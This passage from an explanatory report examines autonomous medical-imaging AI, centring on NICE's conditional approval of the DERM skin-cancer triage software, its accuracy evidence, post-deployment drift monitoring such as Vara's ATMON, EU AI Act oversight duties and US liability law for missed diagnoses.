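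NHS England now recommends that hospitals consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It also wants patients to give informed consent before DERM analyzes their images.

### Why NICE said yes

In its August 2024 draft guidance, NICE's committee asked for more research before the NHS adopted DERM. Several parties challenged the process, and a review panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for early decisions. The panel concluded that the committee would have recommended DERM under that framework, so NICE changed the guidance to recommend it on procedural grounds, not because of a new trial.

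NICE published the final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, on May 1, 2025. It allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor DERM's performance, and a clinician should review every patient with black or brown skin.

The committee had four main sets of accuracy figures for DERM without a second reader:

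| Evidence | Sensitivity for skin cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Company data from NHS services, 2020–2023 | 97% (95% for melanoma) | Not given |
| Study at two NHS trusts | 96–100% | 70–73% |
| DERM-005 | 94% (remote dermatologists: 97%) | 73% (remote dermatologists: 72%) |
| DERM-003 | 96% (face-to-face dermatologists: 94%) | 45% (face-to-face dermatologists: 77%) |

The committee correctly said there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but this is a weak finding because neither comparative study tested whether the two were equivalent, and the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity in DERM-005 runs from 85% to 98%. Elsewhere the committee wrote that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than dermatologists, which is a stronger claim than these studies support.

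In DERM-005, DERM and the remote dermatologists cleared almost the same share of harmless lesions. A hospital that already reviews photographs remotely would therefore gain little from DERM's sorting, but it would save work because nobody would have to look at the photographs that DERM clears. NICE's assessors estimated that using DERM this way could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists on the urgent pathway, but the committee was unsure how much time it would free overall.

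NICE asked for evidence on DERM's accuracy compared with remote dermatologists, its accuracy on darker skin, its effect on appointments and the share of lesions it can assess. The *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* shows that NICE downgraded the comparison with dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence in March 2026. NICE rated the existing comparison as "good indirect evidence" but still rates the evidence on darker skin and on resources as limited.

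### Too few cancers on darker skin

None of the people in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. This is partly because skin cancer is much rarer in people with darker skin. Fewer than 0.5% of British diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups.

The company's data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small. Even a collection of 10,000 British skin cancers would include at most about 50 from Black and Asian patients. Software that found all 50 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. DERM also can't assess palms and soles, where Black and Asian people are more likely to have lesions.

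Skin Analytics replies that DERM's certification covers all skin types. Its system can still send patients with the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale to a clinician before discharge. The company says they make up 2 to 4% of patients, so the extra reviews add little work.

The company also told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers end up on routine waiting lists, where Black and Asian patients are overrepresented. DERM can't correct this serious fault when it assesses only patients whom a GP has already referred as urgent.

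### Checking a negative result without a biopsy

The largest set of accuracy figures comes from the company, Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work there, analyzes results from December 2023 to November 2025. The numbers of missed cases below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Lesion | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Missed, approximately |
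|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including the earliest stage | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |
| Precancers | 2,651 | 94.6% | 143 |

For invasive melanoma alone, which has grown beyond the top layer of skin, DERM's sensitivity was 98.1%. It therefore missed a larger share of the melanomas still confined to that layer, for which a delay is less dangerous.

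These figures are more believable than the 100% sensitivity for melanoma reported in EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023), a press release from a European dermatology congress. DERM found all 59 melanomas in that study, but software with a true sensitivity of 96.9% would find all 59 about one time in six.

The newer figures are probably still somewhat too high. Doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless, so McLauchlan and colleagues used a dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference standard for benign lesions without a biopsy. Every lesion had a second read, which could catch DERM's mistakes, but if DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a melanoma for a mole, it counted as a correct clearance. The accuracy figures also exclude another 22.5% of the lesions, which had no confirmed outcome.

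DERM also did much worse on the harder benign lesions. It cleared 87% of the benign lesions that a dermatologist had diagnosed by eye, but only 24% of those that had looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

Autonomous discharge removes the second reader, who used to find some of the cancers the software missed. The error is then discovered only if the patient seeks help again, a doctor diagnoses the cancer, and the hospital or the company connects the diagnosis with the earlier discharge.

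NICE's *Approach to research* suggests two ways to check the software's negative results. A panel of experts can review the cases, ideally with the clinical information that would have been available at the time, or researchers can follow patients to see who is later found to have cancer. Panel review is faster, but the experts can make the same mistake as the software if the photograph shows too little. Follow-up depends on good records.

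An independent study, the University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM*, could supply that follow-up. Researchers will use the NHS records of at least 200,000 adults, about half of them from services with DERM, to compare autonomous use, DERM with remote review, remote review alone and direct referral to a specialist. Skin Analytics will not control the analysis. The study is still being set up, though hospitals have been discharging patients on DERM's assessment alone since 2024.

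### What 99.8% means

In its 2025 announcement, Skin Analytics claimed "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. Both figures come from Edge Health's report. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes clear that they are negative predictive values for melanoma alone, so they exclude squamous cell and basal cell carcinomas.

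| Who or what clears the patients | Cancers counted | Negative predictive value | People with cancer per 10,000 discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM, in Edge Health's report | Melanoma | 99.8% | 20 |
| Face-to-face dermatologists, in the same report | Melanoma | 98.9% | 110 |
| DERM, in the company's 2026 data | Melanoma | 99.9% | 10 |
| DERM, in the company's 2026 data | All skin cancers | 99.5% | 50 |
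| A program that clears everyone | Melanoma | 97.9% | About 210 |

The last row uses the company's 2026 data, in which about 2.1% of the lesions with a known outcome were melanomas. That gives a baseline of about 210 melanomas per 10,000 lesions, compared with the 10 to 20 that DERM leaves.

The figure of 110 for dermatologists is harder to accept. It would mean that they miss more than five times as many melanomas per discharge as DERM, but the direct comparisons that NICE considered found that the two had similar sensitivity for skin cancer as a whole.

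Public bodies have repeated such numbers loosely. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Skin Cancer* overstated DERM's abilities by claiming that it can "distinguish between benign and cancerous skin lesions with nearly 99.7% accuracy". In the studies NICE considered, DERM flagged between 27% and 55% of the lesions that were not cancer. Patients can be confident in a benign result, but those flagged for cancer still have a good chance of not having it.

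### The dermatologists' objections

The British Association of Dermatologists published a letter in December 2022 about using AI on urgent referrals. Skin Analytics said in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it was "extremely disappointed" and had tried repeatedly to contact the association. In its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), the company argued that dermatologists could not meet demand without new technology, because 11% of urgent patients were waiting more than four weeks for a first assessment. Long waits are a good reason to try DERM, but they don't show how many cancers it misses.

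The British Association of Dermatologists has since taken a more favorable view of AI in general. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), it wants to "harness the promise" of diagnostic AI, with stronger regulation, better data and more training.

The clinical experts who advised NICE pointed out that DERM recognizes only a few kinds of benign lesion, whereas a dermatologist could often diagnose and treat another skin condition at the same appointment. If DERM removes a patient with such a condition from the urgent pathway, the patient may join the routine waiting list instead. The urgent queue gets shorter, but dermatologists may not have any less work. In response to this objection, NICE made the effect on resources an essential question.

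A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can also examine the rest of the skin and find a cancer the GP never noticed. The experts conceded that hospitals don't currently have time for full-body checks, so patients discharged by DERM lose less than this suggests.

Some NHS staff worried that DERM would label too many low-risk lesions as dangerous and cause more biopsies. Staff interviewed at four trusts broadly accepted the software. They found the second read reassuring but were willing to drop it eventually if the data supported that.

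The public members of NICE's committee were more doubtful. They preferred a face-to-face examination and expected that some patients would distrust an all-clear from AI and go back to their GP. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to all three groups. They also preferred software that a clinician uses in a GP surgery to software that patients use alone at home.

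### DERM Zero and the 2026 rollout

In June 2026 Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which works without a dermoscope. According to HospiMedica International's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026), the user photographs the mole twice with any of 33 phone models, once to show where it is and once close up. Within seconds DERM Zero recommends no further action or a referral. It also has a Class III certificate, and the company is offering it through European partners for use in places such as pharmacies and GP surgeries.

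In its launch announcement, Skin Analytics cites a 98% detection rate from monitoring DERM in use. That rate may not hold for ordinary phone photographs, because trained staff in the NHS take DERM's pictures through a dermoscope. Digital Diagnostics' eye software became less sensitive when it moved from a tabletop camera to a handheld one. The negative predictive value for people who check a mole at a pharmacy could also look better than DERM's simply because fewer of them have cancer.

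Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust has evaluated its own service, and Skin Analytics reported in September 2026 that the result was a 62% increase in dermatologist capacity. If that means dermatologists can handle 162 patients in the time that 100 used to take, each patient needs about 38% less of their time. This is roughly consistent with the figure in the trust's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access*, where autonomous use released over 35% of appointments.

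According to Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI*, DERM would discharge 36% of the hospital's patients on its own and the hospital's dermatologists would discharge another 18%, for a total of 54%. The total would be 49% if clinicians reviewed DERM's results, and 37% if remote dermatologists worked without DERM.

In October 2026 the NHS in South East England began introducing DERM at all 18 of its trusts, which will extend it to another 9 million people. Stanciuc reports that 25 trusts in England already used it and that, by the company's count, it has assessed more than 250,000 patients. Much of that use has been supervised, since a dermatologist also reviewed all 116,419 lesions in the company's 2026 analysis.

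Skin Analytics expects the South East to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, freeing about 27,000 appointments a year. If each of those appointments represents one discharged patient, the company's figure of 99.5% implies that about 135 people a year would go home with an undetected skin cancer, including 27 to 54 with melanoma. Dermatologists would also miss some of these cancers, and the shorter queue would let other patients get their diagnosis sooner.

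The South East rollout runs for three years, until about autumn 2029, but NICE's conditional recommendation covers only the three years to May 2028. NICE has warned that it can't recommend DERM for routine use unless the essential gaps in the evidence are filled. It advised hospitals to consider the coming review when negotiating the length of their contracts.

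## What catches errors once the software is in use?

When no clinician checks each result, other safeguards have to catch the software's errors. For an individual patient, the software can reject a bad image or refer a doubtful case to a specialist, and a later screening may find what it missed. Other safeguards track a whole clinic's results and send its cases back to human readers if something looks wrong.

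### Safeguards for the individual patient

The first safeguard is the image-quality check, in which the software rejects inadequate images and gives no result. Under IDx-DR's label, as given in the FDA summary republished by Innolitics, clinics should then either retest the patient immediately or refer the patient to an eye care provider. Treating "no result" as "nothing found" would miss cases, because roughly a quarter of the patients whose images the software rejected in the 2017 trial had more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

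An image-quality check can't detect when the software misreads a sharp image. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes a way to estimate how far to trust a single result. Five independent models analyze the same scan as the main model, and the system measures how well they agree with it. The method doesn't need access to the main model's inner workings, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial product. The researchers tested it on brain bleeds, aiming to help radiologists who still review the scans. Autonomous software could use it to send disputed cases to a person, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that all six models make.

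Vara's *Challenging the status quo* explains that its software sorts mammograms into normal, highly suspicious and "no classification", which is for scans it isn't confident about. In autonomous use, radiologists read every scan outside the normal group. The American eye devices have no middle group, so the operating point determines whether a doubtful patient gets a referral or an all-clear. In either design, if the software confidently makes a mistake, such as scoring a mammogram with a tumor as clearly normal, no check on the individual case catches it.

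The next safeguard is another test. IDx-DR's label says that patients with a negative result should be "strongly encouraged" to test again at an appropriate point. Many patients don't return on time, and the software may repeat its mistake when they do. Some products also have no repeat test. Breast-screening programs invite women back at regular intervals, but a hospital patient may have no reason to get another chest X-ray after ChestLink clears the first. Patients discharged by DERM are advised to watch the lesion, so they have to notice any error themselves.

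### Vara's monitoring system

Checks on individual patients won't reveal performance drift, in which the software becomes less accurate at a particular clinic. Vara attributes drift to new hardware, sites with different workflows, and changes in who attends screening, for example when European programs extend their age limits.

Vara's system for detecting drift, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), grew out of the company's practice of tracking every case since its first clinical use in Germany in 2019. Vara lists the signals ATMON follows at each site but says little about how to interpret them, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

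| Signal | What a change could mean | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | The threshold now closes more or fewer scans than intended | Within days or weeks |
| Mammography hardware | A new machine produces images that the software scores differently | At once |
| System health | Images are failing to arrive, or the software is failing to process them | At once |
| Daily performance signals (not specified) | The scores have shifted | Within days or weeks |
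| Recall rate | Radiologists are calling back more or fewer women | Within weeks or months |
| Cancer detection rate | Screening is finding fewer cancers, or the women are healthier | After months or years |

A study summarized by the University of St. Gallen shows why the threshold and the hardware need monitoring. The researchers ran a commercial program, which the summary doesn't name, on 22,673 mammograms from three machines. The program's accuracy differed significantly between machines, and when all three used the same threshold, screening with the software was notably worse than ordinary double reading by radiologists. Setting a threshold for each machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but performance on one machine remained poor. At a site with that machine, adjusting the threshold would not have been enough, and radiologists would have had to read every mammogram.

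ATMON acts when a signal moves outside "defined limits". In its public descriptions, Vara doesn't give those limits or explain how long a signal must stay outside them or how a site returns to autonomous use. Without this information, outsiders can't judge how much protection the system provides.

Any limit is a compromise between slow alarms and false ones. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool from factory quality control. In its simplest form, the chart keeps a running total S:

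S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + today's value − expected value − allowance)

The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total, S. One odd day barely changes S, but a run of slightly odd days can push it past the limit that triggers an alarm.

Suppose a site screens 64 women a day, about the average in PRAIM, Vara's German study. The software normally closes 57% of scans, but then starts closing 62%. With an allowance of 2.5 percentage points and a limit of 30, the chart would take about 12 days on average to raise the alarm and would give a false alarm about once a year. Halving the limit would cut the delay to about 6 days, but false alarms would come about every six weeks.

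When a signal crosses one of ATMON's limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every scan. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that the system can make this switch automatically. But in the 12 days before the alarm, the site in the example would have closed about 480 scans under faulty conditions. Vara's descriptions don't cover whether radiologists then read those scans.

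A single site could probably cope with the extra work. Radiologists at an average PRAIM site would have to resume reading about 1,100 scans a month. At the 39 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists spent on each scan tagged normal, double reading would take about 24 hours a month. But a fault in the software itself could affect every site at once. If all of the 250,000 monthly screenings that Vara reports used autonomous triage, returning to double reading would take about 3,000 hours a month, and programs that had cut their staff might not find enough radiologists.

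Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describes ATMON as "run by us". The system also tunes each site's thresholds, and clinics learn of its findings and decisions in review sessions. The company that sells the software therefore judges whether it is still safe to use without clinician review. A scandal over missed cancers would badly hurt Vara, but the company also has a reason not to switch off the feature its customers paid for. An independent registry, like the one the American College of Radiology wants for assistive software, would reduce this conflict of interest.

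### Why missed disease is hard to see

Specialists catch false positives quickly because they examine the patient or read the scan after the software flags a problem. Nobody rereads the scans that the software has marked as normal, so a missed cancer may be found only months or years later, when the patient notices a lump or attends her next screening.

Vara used to have a faster way to find these mistakes. *Challenging the status quo* describes how the company reviewed how often radiologists overruled the software and compared their decisions with biopsy results. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers in scans the software had tagged normal. Once the software closes the scans it tags normal on its own, radiologists can no longer overrule it on them, so Vara loses this way of finding errors in the cases it most needs to check.

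The remaining evidence accumulates very slowly. In PRAIM, when neither radiologist could see the software's "normal" tag, they found one cancer for every 4,287 scans tagged normal. If that is the usual miss rate, a site that closes 38,600 scans without clinician review should expect about 9 missed cancers, or 18 if the rate doubles. Because both counts vary by chance, an alarm set at 15 missed cancers has about a 4% chance of going off when the rate hasn't changed and a 79% chance of detecting a doubling.

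An average PRAIM site screened about 23,000 women a year. If the software closed 57% of their scans, the site would need about three years to reach 38,600 closed scans, plus the time it takes for the missed cancers to surface. If doctors traced only half of the missed cancers back to the earlier scan, the site would need about six years.

Even this is optimistic, because some women develop tumors that nobody could have seen on their last mammogram. Suppose these appear at 0.88 per 1,000 women, half the rate of interval cancers in the comparison group of Sweden's MASAI trial. A site that counted every cancer diagnosed after a closed scan would need about 135,000 closed scans, or ten years, to detect the doubling with similar confidence. Radiologists can shorten that time by judging whether each tumor was already visible on the woman's last mammogram.

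ATMON's cancer detection signal could reveal a large drop in detection, such as the loss of a quarter of the cancers, but not a small rise in misses. The average site finds about 150 cancers a year. Doubling the miss rate would remove about 3 of them, while chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 12. Early data from Vara's own monitoring show the same difficulty. Byng, Bunk and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked for Vara, estimated that the odds of finding a cancer were 11% higher when radiologists used the software, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 31% higher.

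Combining data from many sites helps catch faults they share. If all of Vara's customers used autonomous triage, they would close 38,600 scans in a little over a week, though the company would still have to wait for the missed cancers to appear. Combining data doesn't help catch a fault at one site, because the other sites' results would hide it.

A clinic could also ask radiologists to read a random sample of closed scans. With a 5% sample, an average site would find a missed cancer only about once every six or seven years. The sample would be more useful for spotting blurred images and badly positioned breasts, which are much more common.

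### ChestLink's three stages

Oxipit tries to find ChestLink's errors at a hospital before the software works alone.

| Stage | Who reports the normal X-rays | How the hospital can find a wrong clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective analysis | Radiologists have already reported them | ChestLink analyzes up to a couple of years of old X-rays, and staff examine possible misses case by case |
| Supervised use | Radiologists, while ChestLink runs in the background | Oxipit and the hospital analyze each disagreement between the software and the radiologist |
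| Autonomous use | ChestLink | Periodic audits, and a dashboard on which staff can trace every case |

The first stage shows a hospital how many of its X-rays ChestLink could clear, so if the saving would be small, the hospital can find out without spending much. The second stage shows how the software performs on current patients and equipment. Neither stage can reveal an abnormality that the software and the radiologist both missed, and the British study of ChestLink had the same limitation.

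Supervised use has to last long enough to reveal rare errors. In the British study, about one in 650 cleared X-rays had a clinically significant disagreement. To be 95% confident that its own rate is lower, a hospital would need about 1,950 cleared X-rays in a row without such a disagreement. If ChestLink cleared the same share of X-rays as it did in Copenhagen, the hospital would have to run about 23,000 through it to reach that number. A clinic with a larger share of healthy patients would need far fewer X-rays.

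During supervised use, a radiologist also reports on every X-ray that ChestLink would have cleared, so auditors can compare the two reports. Once the software works autonomously, auditors need to ask a radiologist to read the image before they can make that comparison. Results from the supervised stage become less relevant when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Staged deployment measures misses directly but only for a limited time, so a hospital still needs continuous monitoring afterward.

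### Changes to the software and the scanner

An update can suddenly change the software's error rates. When the FDA authorized IDx-DR, it required a protocol that specifies how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company must get a new 510(k) clearance before selling a version with a change that large, but it can make smaller changes without one. The protocol therefore relies on the company to judge correctly whether an update needs clearance.

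In December 2024 the FDA published its final recommendations for predetermined change control plans, under which it approves a company's future updates in advance. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), a company that wants to update a model without a new approval must describe how it will collect data and retrain the software, and must monitor the software's quality in real use. This monitoring goes beyond what the special controls for eye devices require. But monitoring can confirm that an update is safe only if it detects missed disease, which may take years for a rare disease. A company can get a faster answer by running the old and new versions on stored images with known diagnoses, as Digital Diagnostics did in 2022.

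Hospitals also make changes that the software company doesn't control, such as installing a new scanner or updating the program that processes its images. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists covers the effects of software and scanner updates in an appendix to its guide *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*. In a draft, the College urges departments to be particularly vigilant after such changes, because they can affect performance unexpectedly. It also advises hospitals to report AI errors through their usual incident system, discuss them at learning meetings and share audit results with other hospitals that use the same product. This is sensible advice, but a department can report an error only after someone notices it.

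### One report in eight years

As of late May 2026, eight years after the first authorization, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database listed only one adverse event report for autonomous eye-screening devices, the 2025 case of glaucoma and raised eye pressure.

At the error rates in the 2017 trial, though, IDx-DR would miss the disease in about 130 of every 10,000 people tested if 10% had it. Most of those misses would probably cause no injury, since the software mainly overlooks mild disease and a later exam may still find it in time. The lack of reports is therefore partly what we would expect from a reasonably safe device.

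It is also what we would expect if nobody traced the injuries to the software. A patient who loses vision after a false all-clear has to see an eye doctor, who has to learn about the earlier test and work out whether the disease was already present at the time. That may require the old photographs and a second opinion. Even then, the doctor or the company may not report a confirmed miss. According to the label, the software misses about 13% of cases, so they may regard the miss as normal performance and not a malfunction. The database is therefore poor evidence of how often the devices harm patients. To find out, researchers would have to give a sample of patients with negative results a full eye exam, or follow their medical records.

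### What the European AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if a notified body has to assess them. ChestLink, DERM and Vara's software all fall into this category. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that industry groups wanted medical device law alone to set the requirements, but the 2026 amendments kept medical devices under both laws.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight duty. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

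- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a person to review every case. Article 14 does require human review for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The lawmakers did not require a similar check for medical devices.

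The power to reverse a result in any particular situation is the hardest requirement to reconcile with autonomous reporting, because a radiologist can't disagree with a normal report that no radiologist has seen. A clinic could plausibly comply by letting its radiologists reread any closed scan and return the site to full reading whenever they choose. ATMON's automatic switch may not be enough alone, because the article requires oversight by people. Clinic staff who learn of problems only in periodic review sessions would have little chance to intervene.

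Official guidance can be read to support both views. The group of national regulators that coordinates EU device policy accepts that human oversight can be one of a manufacturer's risk-control measures, alongside safe design and alarms (MDCG, 2025). It also wants designs that allow human intervention in critical decisions, and an opponent of autonomous reporting could argue that clearing a mammogram is such a decision. But the group says that a highly autonomous surgical system should not let a person intervene in critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. Monitoring without case review can probably satisfy the AI Act if people at the clinic can see the warning signals and act on them.

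No regulator has yet had to decide this, because the duty does not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set that date, a year later than planned. The Next Web therefore calls Vara "early rather than compliant".

The duty will apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before then can keep selling the same model under the exemption. This gives companies a reason to put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include software for public hospitals and screening programs, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

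The duty could also narrow before it takes effect. The amendments let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

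## Who is liable when no clinician looked?

Suppose a medical assistant at an American clinic photographs the eyes of a woman with diabetes. Diagnostic software reports no more than mild retinopathy, and her doctor tells her to come back in a year. Her disease is actually worse, and by the time an eye doctor finds it, she has permanently lost part of her sight. She could sue the company that made the software, the clinic, the doctor who ordered the test or the assistant who took the pictures.

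No court appears to have ruled on a case in which no clinician reviewed the AI's diagnosis. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) reports that courts had not yet directly addressed liability for any medical AI. Stanford HAI (2024) adds that patients have faced various problems in the few software cases that courts have decided. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, over a death that followed the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company that sells autonomous software would struggle to use that defense, because the software's selling point is that no doctor has to make the diagnosis.

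### Four possible defendants

| Defendant | Claim | What the patient must prove about the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Negligence | It developed or tested the software without reasonable care |
| Software company | Product liability | The software had a dangerous defect or lacked a necessary warning, however careful the company was |
| Ordering doctor | Malpractice | A competent doctor in the same field would have acted differently |
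| Clinic | Responsibility for its staff | Someone working for the clinic was negligent |
| Clinic | Its own negligence | It chose or checked the software carelessly |
| Camera operator | Negligence | The operator took or handled the pictures carelessly |

For every claim, the patient must also prove that the failing caused her injury. In each case the standard is "more likely than not".

Product liability seems the natural claim against the software company, because the patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. But most courts have hesitated to apply it to healthcare software, according to the *Research Handbook*. They have treated the software as a service that advises a physician, who then decides. That reasoning doesn't fit autonomous software well, because no physician decides whether the woman's retina is diseased. The FDA also regulates the software as a medical device,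 and has no authority over doctors' services. Both facts make it easier to argue that the software is a product.

She would still have to show what was wrong with it. A missed diagnosis isn't enough, because IDx-DR's label discloses that it misses about 13% of cases. If the hemorrhages are plain in her photographs, an expert witness could argue that a better design would have found them. Her lawyers could also run the same photographs through the same version of the software again, whereas a radiologist's original reading can't be repeated. If the disease lay outside the photographs, she would have to challenge the decision to take only two pictures of each eye, which the FDA accepted.

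The *Research Handbook* gives an example of a stronger claim. A company trains its software mainly on data from White patients, and the software fails a Black patient. The patient could argue that the training was a design defect and, if the label didn't mention the limitation, could also sue over the missing warning.

*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that is negligent because it doesn't keep its test data separate from its training data, so its accuracy figures can't be trusted. It adds that a hospital could sue for breach of contract if the software doesn't meet the agreed specification. The patient normally isn't a party to that contract, so this claim would mainly help the hospital recover its own losses.

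The doctor is in a fairly strong position. Most legal experts hold clinicians responsible for the decision when they confirm or reject an AI's suggestion, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, but the woman's doctor made no such decision about her retina. Malpractice depends on whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. Saenz and colleagues point out that the American Diabetes Association's guidelines already accept some autonomous screening, and expect judges and juries to favor a doctor who follows a rigorously validated system. One of them, Abràmoff, has a company that sells such a system to these doctors, but the *Research Handbook* supports the general point that malpractice law rarely holds a doctor liable for standard care that turns out badly, whatever the AI recommended.

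Doctors face a harder case when the AI recommends something unusual. The *Research Handbook* describes an experiment in which Tobia, Nielson and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 people, standing in for jurors, stories about patients who were injured after a doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice. The participants generally didn't blame doctors for following the AI, even when it wrongly recommended nonstandard treatment. Real juries hear expert witnesses, and most cases never reach a jury, so the result only hints at how trials would go.

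A doctor can still be liable for mistakes unrelated to reading the image, such as ordering the test for a patient whom the label excludes because of blurred vision, treating "no result" as an all-clear, or failing to pass on a referral.

If the camera operator made the mistake, the clinic will usually pay, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. An operator who gave up after one blurred photograph would be easy to blame, but one who followed the training and whose pictures the software accepted has a good defense, because the quality check exists to catch bad pictures. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the hospital may not be liable for their mistakes under the employer rule. The patient may then rely on apparent authority, a related rule that applies when a hospital presents a contractor as its own.

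The legal scholar Scott Schweikart has argued that if a court considered the AI fully autonomous, the clinic couldn't be liable for it as if it were a member of staff, because the software would be outside the clinic's control. The *Research Handbook* calls such questions speculative and notes that apparent authority doesn't depend on control. It considers it more plausible that a court would ask whether the clinic chose the software carefully and reviewed its performance periodically, much as a hospital must check the record of a doctor it hires. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, an older case about jaw implants, a New Mexico court considered whether a hospital should investigate the devices it uses. The court worried that hospitals would repeat the FDA's work with less data, and left the question open. A family practice that bought FDA-cleared eye software could raise the same objection.

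### Proving that the miss caused the harm

Causation may be the patient's biggest problem. Because the software didn't give her retinopathy, she has to prove that an earlier diagnosis would probably have saved her sight.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias* estimates that about 35% of people with untreated, more than mild retinopathy have at least moderate vision loss within three years. Suppose 100 such patients get a false all-clear and no further test in that time, and 35 of them lose vision. If prompt care would have cut that number to 15, the miss caused 20 of the 35 losses, or 57%, and each of the 35 patients can show that it probably caused their loss. If prompt care would have cut the number only to 20, the miss caused 15 of the losses, or 43%. On those figures alone, none of the 35 can prove their case, because none can show that the miss probably caused their loss. Some states soften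 this requirement by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

Patients whose disease the software misses usually have an even harder time winning in court, because most have the mildest disease it is meant to detect. An eye specialist would often have monitored them without treating them, so the company could argue that a correct result would have changed nothing for a year or more.

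The defendants can also blame one another. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, from NSO, an insurance program for nurses, lists factors that affect a patient's chance of compensation, including how severe the harm is, how easily the patient can prove negligence and causation, and how the blame divides among the developer, the clinicians, the hospital and the patient. A woman who skipped her next two screenings would have a weaker case against every defendant.

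### When FDA authorization blocks a lawsuit

American patients bring these claims under state law, which federal law sometimes overrides, or "preempts". Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from setting safety or effectiveness requirements for a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. A verdict that a device should have had a different design can count as such a requirement. Under two Supreme Court decisions, which the *Research Handbook* explains in detail, whether federal law preempts a claim depends on how the device reached the market.

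In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker that had reached the market through a 510(k). The Court let the case go ahead. It reasoned that a 510(k) review is "focused on equivalence, not safety". It also found the federal rules on manufacturing and labeling too general to displace state law.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that ruptured in a patient's coronary artery during heart surgery. The device had premarket approval, for which the FDA examines safety and effectiveness. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocked the patient's claims. Patients can still bring state claims that a company with premarket approval broke the FDA's requirements, but they usually can't argue that the approved design was unsafe.

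Neither decision covers a De Novo device, and the *Research Handbook* gives arguments for both sides. Premarket approval is the more demanding route, so a judge could limit the protection to devices that went through it. But a De Novo applicant also has to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and to explain how the special controls provide it. The question will remain unsettled until the Supreme Court decides it.

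For autonomous eye software, the De Novo question mainly concerns the first version of IDx-DR. Its later versions and its competitors all have 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* probably lets patients sue over them. Their makers could reply that the devices must also meet the special controls, which are much more specific than the rules at issue in *Lohr*. That argument would be strongest against claims about missing warnings, because the special controls prescribe some warnings, and weaker against claims about accuracy, because the FDA set no minimum.

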